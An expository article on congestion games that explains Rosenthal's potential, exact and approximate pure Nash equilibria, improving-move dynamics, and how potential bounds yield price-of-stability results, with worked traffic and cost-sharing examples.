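# Potential functions in congestion games, and how nearly minimal potential yields approximate equilibria

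## What is a congestion game, and when is a state an equilibrium or nearly one?

A congestion game is a mathematical model of people who share facilities that become slower or more expensive as more people use them. In the usual example, road traffic, each driver picks a route, and the time a road takes depends on how many other drivers use it. The American economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the model in 1973, and researchers have since applied it to communication networks, jobs that compete for machines, and groups that split a bill.

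No one directs the traffic in such a game, and each driver considers only her own travel time, but the traffic can still settle. Rosenthal showed why by assigning a number, called Rosenthal's potential, to every possible arrangement of the drivers. When one driver changes route, the potential changes by exactly as much as her travel time, so no driver can gain by switching when the potential is at its minimum. But the minimum can be very hard to find, and an algorithm may have to stop at a value that is merely low. What a low potential guarantees each driver depends on how we define "nearly content", and the two usual definitions give different results when some drivers have long trips and others short ones.

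### Players, resources and costs

The model has a finite number n of players and a finite set of resources (the roads). Each player has a list of strategies to choose from, and a strategy is a set of resources, as a route is a set of roads. Each resource e has a latency function f_e, where f_e(x) is the cost that every user of e pays when x players use it. Only the number of users matters, not who they are. Unless stated otherwise, latencies are non-negative and never fall as the number of users grows. (Falling latencies do have a use: Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games*, study them as a model of cost sharing, where a bigger crowd means a smaller share for each.)

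A state S is one choice of strategy for every player. Write n_e(S) for the number of players on resource e in state S. The cost of player u is then the sum of the latencies she meets:

c_u(S) = sum of f_e(n_e(S)) over the resources e in u's strategy.

The social cost C(S) is the sum of all the players' costs. Each of the n_e(S) users of a resource e incurs a cost of f_e(n_e(S)) from it, so C(S) is also the sum of n_e(S) · f_e(n_e(S)) over all resources. *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, also considers the highest cost of any player as a social cost, but the sum is more common and is the one used here.

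*Introduction to Congestion Games* (Kesselheim, 2020), a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which a player lowers her own cost but raises the social cost. Drivers 2 and 3 have to use a central road, which has latency x when x drivers use it. Driver 1 can take the central road or a road of her own that always costs 4. If she takes her own road, the three drivers' costs are 4, 2 and 2, for a social cost of 8. If she takes the central road, each driver pays 3 and the social cost is 9. She therefore moves to the central road, because this saves her 1, even though it costs the other two drivers 1 more each.

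A player deciding whether to switch routes must count herself among the users of each road she would join. She compares her present cost with the total latency on the new route. Each road she would join contributes f_e(n_e(S) + 1) to that total, and each road that both routes share contributes its current latency, f_e(n_e(S)).

### Special classes of games

A game is symmetric if all players have the same strategies. In a network game, the resources are the edges of a graph, and each player's strategies are the paths from her start to her destination, so the game is symmetric when all players share the same start and destination. In a singleton game, every strategy consists of one resource, as when shoppers each pick a checkout queue. Bilò and colleagues point out that every singleton game can be represented as a network game. If every player may use every resource, the network is a set of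 parallel edges between two nodes.

Games can also be classified by their latencies. A polynomial latency of degree d has the form a_0 + a_1·x + ... + a_d·x^d with no negative coefficients, and a linear latency is the case d = 1, that is, ax + b. Here "linear" covers all latencies of the form ax + b, as it does for Christodoulou and Koutsoupias and for Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2018) in *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*. Bilò and colleagues call ax + b "affine" and keep "linear" for the case b = 0.

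If a latency function is a polynomial of degree d with non-negative coefficients, one more user multiplies the latency by at most 2^d, so a linear latency at most doubles and a quadratic one at most quadruples. General latency functions have no such bound. A latency may be 0 for up to three users and enormous for four, and Scheder and Tantow (2025), in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems*, use resources of this kind to build games whose equilibria are hard to compute.

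### Equilibrium, and two drivers who both take the long way

A pure Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a state in which every player's cost is already as low as she can make it by switching alone. In symbols, S is an equilibrium if c_u(S) ≤ c_u(S') for every player u and every state S' that differs from S only in u's strategy. "Pure" means that each player chooses a single strategy instead of randomising among several. Every congestion game has at least one equilibrium, by Rosenthal's argument, and may have several. The inequality allows ties, so a player in an equilibrium may have another strategy that is exactly as good as her own.

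A game with only two drivers illustrates both facts. The drivers live in neighbouring suburbs and work in the same city centre. Road r1 runs from driver 1's suburb to the centre, and road r2 runs from driver 2's suburb to the centre. Street s leads from driver 1's suburb to driver 2's, and a separate street t leads back. All four have latency x. Driver 1 can go direct, using {r1}, or detour through the other suburb, using {r2, s}. Driver 2 can go direct, using {r2}, or detour, using {r1, t}.

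| State | Driver 1 pays | Driver 2 pays | Social cost | Best saving from switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go direct | 1 | 1 | 2 | none |
| Driver 1 detours, driver 2 goes direct | 3 | 2 | 5 | driver 1 saves 2 |
| Driver 1 goes direct, driver 2 detours | 2 | 3 | 5 | driver 2 saves 2 |
| Both detour | 2 | 2 | 4 | none |

The state where both drivers go direct is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched to her detour would raise her cost from 1 to 3. The state where both detour is also an equilibrium. Driver 1 is then alone on r2 and on s, so her cost is 2. If she switched to r1, she would share it with driver 2, and her cost would still be 2. The same holds for driver 2 by symmetry. Both costs would fall to 1 if they switched together, but the definition only covers switches by one player at a time.

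Here the worse equilibrium has twice the lowest possible social cost. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest social cost of any state. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found that with linear latencies and two players it is at most 2, so this example reaches the maximum. For three or more players the maximum is 5/2. A similar but larger game reaches it, with the players arranged in a ring. Each player has a short strategy of two resources and a long one of three, and when all take the long one, each has cost 5 rather than the 2 it would have if all took the short one.

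That bad equilibrium also depends on a tie, since a player who switched back to the short strategy would still have a cost of 5. *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (van den Bosse, Uetz and Walter, 2022) gives another example, drawn as a road network. When its two players have equal weight, the equilibrium has a total cost of 6, compared with an optimal 3, and each player's alternative route would cost her exactly as much as her current one.

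A small change in latency can break an equilibrium that depends on a tie. Suppose roadworks change the latency of s and t from x to x + 0.01. When both drivers detour, each now has a latency of 2.01, and either could reduce it to 2 by going direct. The state is no longer an equilibrium, although hardly any real driver would notice a difference of 0.01.

### Nearly an equilibrium, by a factor or by an amount

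This is one reason to relax the definition. Caragiannis and colleagues note that approximate equilibria may suit practical decisions better than exact ones because they can absorb small errors in the model. They also note that exact equilibria can be too hard to compute efficiently. For road traffic, Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, list some everyday reasons: drivers lack accurate travel times, treat nearly equal routes as equal, prefer a road they know, or follow a navigation app that suggests a route close enough to the fastest.

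Real drivers also seem not to reach an exact equilibrium. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tracked residents of the Minneapolis–St. Paul area by GPS for eight to thirteen weeks and found that most did not choose the shortest path. *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* (2018) found that about 28% of observed routes coincided completely with the shortest path at the travel times drivers experienced, or 38.2% when ignoring differences of up to 10% of the route. These percentages measure how much the routes overlap, though, and a driver on a quite different route may be losing only seconds. They are decent evidence against exact equilibrium but give little indication of how much slack a better definition would need.

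The more common relaxation works by a factor. For a number α of at least 1, a state S is an α-approximate equilibrium if no player can, by switching alone, cut her cost by more than a factor α:

c_u(S) ≤ α · c_u(S') for every player u and every S' that differs from S only in u's strategy.

With α = 1, this is the definition of an exact equilibrium. A switch that cuts the mover's cost by more than a factor q is a q-move, so an α-approximate equilibrium is a state in which nobody has an α-move. Scheder and Tantow describe the players as lazy because they switch only when it reduces their cost significantly. After the roadworks, the state where both drivers detour is a 1.005-approximate equilibrium, since 2.01/2 = 1.005. In the original game, the states where only one driver detours are 3-approximate equilibria, but not α-approximate equilibria for any α < 3, because the driver on the detour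 has cost 3 and could switch to a cost of 1.

Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi (2020), in *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, trace this notion to work by Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos on traffic with infinitely many tiny drivers. Authors write the factor α in terms of ε in different ways. Cheng and Jiang use α = 1 + ε, so ε = 0.1 means α = 1.1. Others let ε be the largest fraction of her current cost that a player could still save by switching strategies, which gives α = 1/(1−ε), or about 1.11 for ε = 0.1. The two conventions nearly agree for small ε but differ more as ε grows, and at ε = 0.5 the first gives 1.5 and the second gives 2.

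The other relaxation works by an amount. A state is an additive ε-equilibrium if no player can lower her cost by more than ε by switching alone, that is, c_u(S) ≤ c_u(S') + ε. (In the literature it often goes by "ε-Nash".) The two definitions can disagree badly about the same state, and one line of numbers is enough to see it:

Saving 1 reduces a cost of 1,000 by a factor of about 1.001 and a cost of 2 by a factor of 2.

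The additive definition sets the same limit on savings for these two players. If neither can save more than 1, the state is an additive 1-equilibrium, even if the second player could halve her cost. The multiplicative definition makes the limit proportional to each player's cost. In a 1.1-approximate equilibrium, the player whose cost is 1,000 could save almost 91 by switching, while the player whose cost is 2 could save at most about 0.18.

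Measuring travel times in seconds instead of minutes multiplies every latency by 60. An α-approximate equilibrium remains one with the same α, but an additive 1-equilibrium becomes an additive 60-equilibrium. However, the multiplicative definition is very strict near zero. If a player has latency 0.01 and could switch to a strategy with latency 0, she violates the multiplicative condition for every α, but satisfies the additive one with ε = 0.01.

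We can convert between the two definitions if the players' costs stay within known bounds. If no player's cost can ever be less than m, an additive ε-equilibrium is also a (1 + ε/m)-approximate equilibrium. If no player's cost in the state is more than M, an α-approximate equilibrium is also an additive equilibrium with ε = (1 − 1/α)·M. The choice of definition hardly matters when m and M are close, but both conversions are nearly useless when some players' costs are a thousand times those of others.

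Under either definition, latencies in an approximate equilibrium can differ noticeably from those in an exact one. Cheng and Jiang give an example, again with infinitely many tiny drivers. A trip has ten stages, and at each stage a driver takes either a variable road, whose latency equals the share of the traffic on it, or a constant road, whose latency is always 1. In the exact equilibrium, everyone takes the variable road at every stage, for a total latency of 10. Now split the drivers into ten equal groups, and let each group take the constant road at a different stage. Each variable road then carries nine tenths of the traffic, so each driver's total latency is 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1. The fastest route, which takes the variable road at every stage, has latency 9. Every driver is therefore within about 1% of her best route, yet her trip is 9% shorter than in the exact equilibrium.

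A low potential might guarantee that no player can save much in absolute terms, or that no player can save much relative to her cost. In a large game, the first guarantee could hold without the second for a player whose cost is small.

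## What is Rosenthal's potential, and why does it follow every player's cost?

Rosenthal's potential of a state S is

Φ(S) = sum over all resources e of [ f_e(1) + f_e(2) + ... + f_e(n_e(S)) ].

If three drivers share a road with latency x, that road adds 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to the potential, although each driver's cost there is 3. *Congestion Games* (Endriss, 2024), a set of lecture slides, explains the potential intuitively by treating f_e(k) as the cost for the k-th player to arrive at e. If the drivers set out one at a time, and each driver's cost is fixed at the latency she finds on arrival, counting herself, then Φ is the sum of these costs.

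The order in which players arrive affects their individual costs but not the sum. The third player to reach a road e always incurs f_e(3), so the costs of three players on e add up to f_e(1) + f_e(2) + f_e(3) in any order. In the two-driver game, suppose driver 1 detours along {r2, s} and driver 2 goes direct along {r2}. If driver 1 arrives first, she incurs a cost of 1 on r2 and 1 on s, and driver 2 then incurs 2. If driver 2 arrives first, driver 2 incurs 1 and driver 1 incurs 2 + 1 = 3. The sum is 4 in both cases.

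If drivers arrive one at a time, the last driver's cost on arrival always equals her cost in the full state, because everyone else is already on the road. Most of the proof follows from this observation.

### One switch, resource by resource

Let player u switch strategy while everyone else stays put, and let S' be the new state. Then

Φ(S) − Φ(S') = c_u(S) − c_u(S').

A function with this property for every player and every switch is an exact potential of the game. To prove that Φ is one, we can let u arrive last, because the order of arrival does not affect Φ. The other players' costs on arrival then add up to the same total Q whichever strategy u chooses. So Φ(S) = Q + c_u(S) and Φ(S') = Q + c_u(S'), which gives Φ(S') − Φ(S) = c_u(S') − c_u(S).

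Kesselheim gives this argument and also a more pedestrian one, which looks at each resource separately. There are four cases:

| Resource e belongs to | Users of e | Change in Φ | Change in u's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| both her old and her new strategy | same | 0 | 0 |
| neither | same | 0 | 0 |
| only the old one | one fewer | −f_e(n_e(S)) | −f_e(n_e(S)) |
| only the new one | one more | +f_e(n_e(S) + 1) | +f_e(n_e(S) + 1) |

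When u leaves a resource, its sum in Φ loses the last term, which equals her cost there before the move. When she joins one, its sum gains a new last term, which equals her cost there after the move. Adding these changes over all resources shows that the change in Φ equals the change in u's total cost.

The proof requires that all users of a resource have the same latency, and that this latency depend only on how many users there are. Latencies need not rise with the number of users, or even be positive, so the identity also covers cost sharing, where they fall. The identity can fail if players have different weights (a lorry slows a road more than a car does), because the sum can then depend on the order in which players arrive.

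In the two-driver game, Φ is 2 when both drivers go direct, since r1 and r2 carry one driver each. When only one driver detours, the shared road contributes 1 + 2 and the connecting street contributes 1, so Φ is 4. When both detour, four roads carry one driver each and Φ is again 4. The game has only four possible switches, apart from their reversals:

| Switch | Mover's cost | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Both go direct; driver 1 changes to her detour | 1 → 3 | 2 → 4 |
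| Both go direct; driver 2 changes to her detour | 1 → 3 | 2 → 4 |
| Driver 1 detours; driver 2 changes to her detour | 2 → 2 | 4 → 4 |
| Driver 2 detours; driver 1 changes to her detour | 2 → 2 | 4 → 4 |

### Improving moves come to an end

A switch is an improving move if it lowers the mover's cost. By the identity, it lowers Φ by the same amount. A sequence of improving moves therefore never repeats a state, and since the game has finitely many states, the sequence must stop. It can only stop at a state where nobody has an improving move, which is an equilibrium. This proves Rosenthal's theorem, from *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* (1973), that every congestion game has at least one pure equilibrium.

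An even shorter proof that an equilibrium exists starts from a state with the lowest Φ. No switch from there can lower Φ, so no player can lower her cost by switching.

The same reasoning applies to any state whose potential no single switch can lower, even if a lower value exists further away. Kesselheim (2018), in *Computing Equilibria in Congestion Games*, states that the equilibria are exactly the local minima of Φ, meaning the states whose potential is no higher than that of any state one switch away. Both directions follow from the identity. If a switch lowers Φ, the player who makes it saves that amount, so the state was not an equilibrium. If a player can save by switching, her switch lowers Φ, so the state was not a local minimum.

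The state where both drivers detour is a local minimum of this kind. It and both neighbouring states have potential 4. But the global minimum is 2, with both drivers going direct, and reaching it takes two switches.

The drivers can get stuck on their detours even without the tie. If the latency of the connecting streets s and t is lowered from x to 0.99x, the potential is 3.98 when both drivers detour, 3.99 when one does and 2 when neither does, so each detouring driver would lose 0.01 by going direct alone. The outcome can now also depend on who moves first. Suppose driver 1 detours and driver 2 goes direct. Driver 1 can save 1.99 by going direct, which takes the pair to the global minimum. Driver 2 can save 0.01 by detouring, and if she moves first, both are stuck on their detours.

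The argument also requires the players to move one at a time. Suppose two drivers share one of two parallel roads, and each road has latency x when x drivers use it. Each driver has cost 2 and could reduce it to 1 by switching roads alone. If both switch at once, they share the other road and each still has cost 2. They can repeat this forever, and Φ remains 3.

### How many moves it can take

The improving moves must end, but they can take a long time. If all latencies are non-negative whole numbers, each improving move lowers Φ by at least 1, so the number of moves is at most the starting value of Φ. That value can be very large, and Kesselheim gives a single-player example in which the sequence is that long. In a version with ten stages, a driver chooses at each stage between a free road and a toll road, and the tolls are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. She starts on the toll road at every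 stage, for a cost of 1,023. She could switch to all ten free roads in one move and pay 0. But she may instead lower her cost by 1 at a time, like a binary counter counting down. She gets from 1,023 to 1,022 by dropping the toll of 1, then to 1,021 by taking that toll back and dropping the toll of 2, and so on for 1,023 improving moves.

This driver's choices are unreasonable, but Kesselheim notes that in some more complicated games, with many players who have only a few strategies each, every sequence of improving moves from certain states is exponentially long.

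Singleton games are much better behaved. Kesselheim's proof is a neat use of the potential. List all the latency values that can occur in the game, at most nm of them for n players and m resources, in increasing order, and replace each value by its place in the list. A player in a singleton game compares just one latency with another, so every improving move in the old game is still improving in the new one. But the new latencies are whole numbers no larger than nm, and the new potential is a sum of n of them, so it is at most n²m. No sequence of improving moves can be longer than that, however large the original latencies were. (The trick fails when strategies contain several resources, because replacing numbers by their ranks can change which of two sums is larger.)

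Bilò and colleagues prove that in a symmetric singleton game whose latencies never fall as users are added, all equilibria have the same potential, so each is a global minimum. An example from Endriss illustrates why. Ten people travel from A to B, and each chooses between a road that always takes 10 minutes and a road that takes x minutes for x users. We can treat each road as a row of places. The first road has ten places that cost 10 each, and the second has places that cost 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The potential of a state is the total cost of the taken places. In an equilibrium, no taken place costs more than the next free one on the other road, or someone would move, so the travellers hold the ten cheapest places. This happens when either nine or ten people take the second road. Both states have Φ = 55, although the travellers spend 91 minutes in total in the first and 100 in the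 second.

### Nobody is trying to lower the potential

Φ is not the social cost. On a road with latency x and two users, the social cost is 2 + 2 = 4 and the potential is 1 + 2 = 3. How much the two can differ depends on the latencies, and one can rise while the other falls. In Kesselheim's three-driver example, driver 1's move to the central road raises the social cost from 8 to 9 but lowers the potential from 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, because Φ changes only by the change in driver 1's own cost.

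Each driver needs to know only the latencies on her own possible routes, not Φ, and the drivers are not cooperating to minimise it. The formula is useful for predicting where they will end up.

### The converse: every exact potential comes from a congestion game

According to *A Mirage of Market Allocation* (2014), Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley coined the name "congestion game" in 1996, in the article that introduced potential games as a subject of their own. They also proved a converse to Rosenthal's result, that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to some congestion game. This means that the players and strategies of the two games can be matched so that everyone has the same cost in corresponding states. In *A universal construction generating potential games* (2016), Kukushkin credits Rosenthal with the other direction, that every congestion game has an exact potential,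 which was implicit in Rosenthal's reasoning.

The converse is surprising at first, because a game with an exact potential need not involve roads or crowds. Endriss gives the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. If both prisoners stay silent, each has a cost of 10, and if both confess, each has a cost of 20. If only one confesses, she has a cost of 0 and the silent one has a cost of 25. An exact potential P for these costs is 15 when both are silent, 5 when one confesses and 0 when both do. A prisoner who confesses while the other is silent saves 10, and P falls from 15 to 5. If the other then confesses too, she saves 5, and P falls from 5 to 0.

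Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues (1999), in *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered*, published an easier proof of the equivalence than the original. The idea is to split each player's cost into two parts. Hold the other players' strategies fixed and let player i vary hers. Her cost and P then change by equal amounts, so the difference between them stays the same. Therefore

c_i(S) = P(S) + D_i,

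where D_i depends only on what the others do. *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* describes this as a characterisation of potential games by "coordination games", in which all players have the same payoff, and "dummy games", in which a player's own choice never affects her payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, D_i is −5 if the other prisoner is silent and 20 if she confesses. A prisoner who stays silent while the other confesses has cost 5 + 20 = 25, as she should.

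It remains to build resources that charge the two parts.

1. For the common part, create one resource for each state S. A player uses it whenever she plays the strategy that she has in S. All n players are on it together only when the state is S, so let its latency be P(S) for n users and 0 for fewer.
2. For the other part, create one resource for each player i and each combination T of the other players' strategies. Player i always uses it. Any other player uses it whenever her strategy differs from the one she has in T. Player i is then alone on it only when the others play exactly T, so let its latency be D_i(T) for one user and 0 for more.

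In any state, player i incurs a cost of P(S) on one resource of the first kind, D_i on one of the second kind, and zero on every other resource. These costs sum to her cost in the original game. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the construction uses eight resources, four of each kind.

These latencies can be negative or can fall as users are added, unlike typical travel times in traffic. In *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games*, Milchtaich (2013) uses a variant of the construction to prove that the equivalent game can always be a network game with non-decreasing latencies, although some edges are open to only one player. The latencies can also be non-negative if we add a constant to each player's costs, which never affects anyone's choice.

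The equivalent game may be far larger than the original. Ten players with two strategies each have 1,024 states, and the two steps above create 1,024 + 5,120 = 6,144 resources, so the construction is of little use for computation. It is useful for showing that a finite game has an exact potential if and only if it is equivalent to a congestion game. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so it is not equivalent to any congestion game.

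Adding a constant to Φ also preserves the identity, because the constant cancels when one potential is subtracted from another. Two exact potentials of the same game can differ only by a constant, since we can get from any state to any other by changing one player's strategy at a time, and the players' costs fix the change in the potential at every step. An added constant does, however, change the ratio between two potentials. In the two-driver game, the state where both detour has Φ = 4, twice the minimum of 2. If we add 100 to Φ, the same state has 104 against a minimum of 102, a difference of less than 2%, though neither driver's cost has changed. Statements that a potential is within some factor of the minimum therefore refer to Rosenthal's formula with nothing added.

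## How far can the potential be from the players' total cost?

The social cost C(S) and the potential Φ(S) are both sums over the resources, so we can compare them one resource at a time. A resource with latency function f and k users adds k · f(k) to the social cost and f(1) + f(2) + ... + f(k) to the potential.

When latencies never fall, none of the k terms in the second sum is larger than f(k), so the sum is at most k · f(k). The last term is f(k) itself and the others are not negative, so the sum is at least f(k). Adding this up over all resources gives an inequality that Caragiannis and colleagues use in their work on approximate equilibria:

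sum of f_e(n_e(S)) over the resources in use ≤ Φ(S) ≤ C(S).

In the two-driver game, when driver 1 detours and driver 2 goes direct, r2 has latency 2 and s has latency 1. These latencies add up to 3, while the potential is 4 and the social cost is 5.

Φ equals C when every resource in use has either a constant latency or a single user. At the other extreme, suppose a road has latency 0 with up to n − 1 drivers and latency 1 with all n. When all n drivers use it, Φ is 1 and C is n. So C can be n times Φ for arbitrary latencies, and a better bound requires some limit on how fast latencies grow.

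### Linear and polynomial latencies

A resource with linear latency ax + b and k users adds a·k(k + 1)/2 + bk to the potential and ak² + bk to the social cost. Twice the potential term minus the cost term is ak + bk, which is nonnegative. Summing over resources gives Φ(S) ≥ C(S)/2 for linear latencies.

The leftover ak + bk is k · f(1), the amount the k users would pay in total if each had the resource to herself. Write L(S) for the total that the players would pay for their present strategies on otherwise empty roads. Then, for linear latencies,

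Φ(S) = (C(S) + L(S)) / 2.

The potential Φ is exactly halfway between the players' total cost C and the total cost they would have if each used the same route alone. When only driver 1 detours, C is 5 and the drivers' costs alone would be 2 and 1, so Φ = (5 + 3)/2 = 4. The potential is close to C/2 only when crowding accounts for nearly all of the cost.

For a polynomial latency of degree d with non-negative coefficients, the bound is Φ(S) ≥ C(S)/(d + 1). We can prove it for each power x^i separately, with i at most d. Draw the numbers 1^i, 2^i, ..., k^i as bars of width 1, with the j-th bar standing between j − 1 and j. The curve x^i never rises above the tops of the bars, because it reaches the height of each bar only at its right-hand edge. The bars therefore cover at least the area under the curve from 0 to k:

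1^i + 2^i + ... + k^i ≥ k^(i+1)/(i + 1) ≥ k · k^i/(d + 1).

The last expression is the term's social cost divided by d + 1. Multiplying by the coefficients and summing gives the bound. For latency x² and ten users, the potential is 385 and the social cost is 1,000, so the ratio is 0.385, not far above 1/3. With two users, the potential is 5 and the social cost is 8, a ratio of 0.625.

### Cost sharing reverses the order

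Now suppose that each resource has a fixed price c, which its users split equally. The latency function is then f(x) = c/x, which falls as users join. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues study this as a model of building a network in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, first presented in 2004. Each player needs to connect certain points, and the resources are the links.

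The k users of a resource pay c between them, so the social cost is the total price of the resources in use. The resource adds c + c/2 + ... + c/k = c · H_k to the potential, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k is the k-th harmonic number. If three people split a taxi fare of 30, the social cost is 30 and the potential is 30 + 15 + 10 = 55. Since H_k is at least 1 and at most H_n,

C(S) ≤ Φ(S) ≤ H_n · C(S).

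The potential is now larger than the players' total cost. The harmonic number H_n grows slowly, roughly like the natural logarithm of n, so H_10 is about 2.9 and H_1000 about 7.5. Anshelevich and colleagues show that the same two inequalities hold if the price rises with the number of users, as long as each additional user adds no more to it than the one before.

### The cost of the state with the lowest potential

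The price of stability compares the best equilibrium with the optimum, the state of lowest social cost. The price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium instead. In the two-driver game the price of stability is 1, because both drivers going direct is an equilibrium and also the optimum.

The price of stability is the natural measure when someone can propose an outcome but cannot enforce it. Anshelevich and colleagues consider a network protocol that suggests a route to each user, who can accept it or defect. In their game, the price of anarchy can be much larger than the price of stability. Suppose n players must connect the same two points and can use either a link of price 1 or a link of price n. If all n use the expensive link, each pays 1, and a player who switched alone would also pay 1. This equilibrium costs n times the optimum, while the equilibrium in which everyone uses the other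 link is optimal.

To bound the price of stability, we need a good equilibrium that we can say something about, and the state of lowest potential is one. Suppose that C(S) ≤ A · Φ(S) and Φ(S) ≤ B · C(S) for every state S. Let S_min have the lowest potential and S_opt the lowest social cost. Then

C(S_min) ≤ A · Φ(S_min) ≤ A · Φ(S_opt) ≤ A · B · C(S_opt).

Since S_min is an equilibrium, the price of stability is at most A · B. The sandwich inequalities supply A and B:

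| Latencies | A | B | S_min costs at most | Exact price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 1 | 2 times the optimum | about 1.577 |
| Polynomial, degree d | d + 1 | 1 | d + 1 times | grows like d + 1 |
| Shared fixed prices | 1 | H_n | H_n times | H_n |
| Any non-decreasing | n | 1 | n times | n |

This is the potential method. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues describe it in *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (2018) as the only known general technique for bounding the price of stability from above.

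The middle step needs only a state whose potential is no higher than that of the optimum. Anshelevich and colleagues therefore start the players at the optimum and let them make improving moves until none remain. Each move lowers Φ, so the resulting equilibrium satisfies the same bound, even if it is not the global minimum. This helps in cost-sharing games, where finding the global minimum is NP-hard, as Fomin, Golovach and colleagues (2013) note in *Minimizing Rosenthal Potential in Multicast Games*. The method also works for resources with both a shared price and a delay. If the delays are polynomials of degree d, then A is d + 1 and B is H_n, so the price of stability is at most (d + 1) · H_n.

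The road in the last row of the table, which has latency 0 for up to n − 1 drivers and latency 1 for n, shows that the factor n cannot be improved. Suppose each driver can instead take her own road with constant latency 1.01. The shared road's latency never exceeds 1, so in the only equilibrium all n drivers use it, and the social cost is n. If one driver took her own road, the social cost would be 1.01.

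### States whose potential is only nearly minimal

An algorithm may return a ρ-approximate minimiser, a state S with Φ(S) ≤ ρ · Φ(S_min). The chain of inequalities survives with one more factor:

C(S) ≤ A · Φ(S) ≤ A · ρ · Φ(S_min) ≤ A · ρ · Φ(S_opt) ≤ ρ · A · B · C(S_opt).

With linear latencies, a state whose potential is within 10% of the minimum has a total cost at most 2.2 times the optimum, whether or not the state is an equilibrium. This does not bound any particular driver's cost relative to the optimum.

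The bound of 2ρ is nearly tight when ρ is large. Suppose nine drivers each choose between a shared road with latency x and a private road with constant latency 1. The minimum potential and the minimum social cost are both 9. If all nine use the shared road, the potential is 45, which is 5 times the minimum, so ρ = 5 and the bound is 10. The social cost is 81, which is 9 times the optimum. With n drivers, ρ is (n + 1)/2 and the social cost is 2ρ − 1 times the optimum.

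Conversely, if a state's total cost is β times the optimum, its potential is at most β · A · B times the minimum, because Φ(S) ≤ B · C(S) = β · B · C(S_opt) ≤ β · B · C(S_min) ≤ β · A · B · Φ(S_min). For linear latencies, the optimum is therefore a 2-approximate minimiser of the potential.

### Where the method is exact and where it is loose

The factor H_n is tight for cost sharing in directed networks. Anshelevich and colleagues give every player a private path, at a price of 1 for player 1, 1/2 for player 2, and so on down to 1/n for player n. Everyone can also share a common path of price 1 + ε, where ε is tiny, and the optimum is for all of them to do so. But player n's share is then (1 + ε)/n, slightly more than the price of her private path, so she leaves. Player n − 1 now owes (1 + ε)/(n − 1), so she leaves as well. The others follow in turn until everyone is on a private path, at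 a total price of H_n, and this is the only equilibrium. Over the whole sequence, the potential falls only from (1 + ε) · H_n to H_n.

The exact bound is harder to find for undirected links, which players can use in either direction. For two players who connect to a common point, Anshelevich and colleagues lower the bound from H_2 = 3/2 to 4/3, which is exact. In 2018, Christodoulou and Gairing still listed the exact bound for larger undirected networks as a long-standing open problem.

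The factor 2 is too high for linear latencies, because the method compares potentials without using the fact that a potential minimiser is an equilibrium. Suppose ten drivers choose between a shared road with latency x and private roads with constant latency 5.5. If all ten share, the potential is 55 and the social cost is 100. If all ten stay private, both are 55. Since the potentials are equal, comparing them cannot exclude a ratio of 100/55, or about 1.82. (With n drivers and private roads of latency (n + 1)/2, the ratio is 2n/(n + 1), which approaches 2.) But the crowded state is not an equilibrium, since any driver could cut her cost from 10 to 5.5 by switching to a private road. The potential minimiser puts five drivers on the shared road and has a social cost of 52.5, while the optimum puts three there and has a social cost of 47.5.

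The sharper argument adds the fact that the drivers are in equilibrium. In an equilibrium S, no player would gain by switching alone to the strategy she has in the optimum. If n_e players use resource e in S and o_e use it in the optimum, adding up these conditions over all players gives

C(S) ≤ sum of o_e · f_e(n_e + 1) over all resources.

This is the Nash inequality. Alone, it leads to the price of anarchy of 5/2, while the potential inequality alone bounds the price of stability by 2. Together they give a smaller bound than either. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias combined them in 2005 to place the price of stability for linear latencies between 1.577 and 1.6. Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues then showed in *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing* (2006) that it is exactly the lower figure, 1 + 1/√3.

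The full proof is in the journal version by Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues (2011). It takes an equilibrium S whose potential is at most that of the optimum, and adds about 0.464 times the potential inequality to 0.536 times the Nash inequality (the exact first weight is 2√3 − 3). After some algebra on each resource, the result is

C(S) ≤ 0.072 · C(S) + 1.464 · C(S_opt),

which rearranges to C(S) ≤ 1.577 · C(S_opt). The algebra also relies on the numbers of users being whole. It would fail on a resource with half a user in the equilibrium and one in the optimum.

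*On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, 2008) describes a family of games that come close to 1.577, which shows that it is the right number. In one of these games, 366 players must use a common road with latency x. Each of another 1,000 players can either join them or take her own private road, which has constant latency 866.5. Each of her two strategies also includes 999 small roads with latency x/2, and every small road belongs to the common-road strategy of one player and the private-road strategy of another.

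- If all 1,000 choose their private roads, each pays 1,366 and the other 366 players pay 366 each. The social cost is 1,499,956.
- If all 1,000 choose the common road, each pays 1,865.5 and the other 366 players pay 1,366 each. The social cost is 2,365,456, or 1.577 times as much.

A player's two strategies cost her the same whatever the others do, so the potential is the same in every state. If the private roads are made slightly slower, the common road is always the better choice. The only equilibrium is then the state with the high total cost, where everyone takes the common road.

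For polynomials of degree d, *Potential Function Minimizers of Combinatorial Congestion Games* (Kleer and Schäfer) credits Christodoulou and Gairing (2016) with the tight bounds, which grow like d + 1. The simple method's bound is therefore nearly tight when d is large. The price of anarchy grows much faster, roughly like (d/log d)^d.

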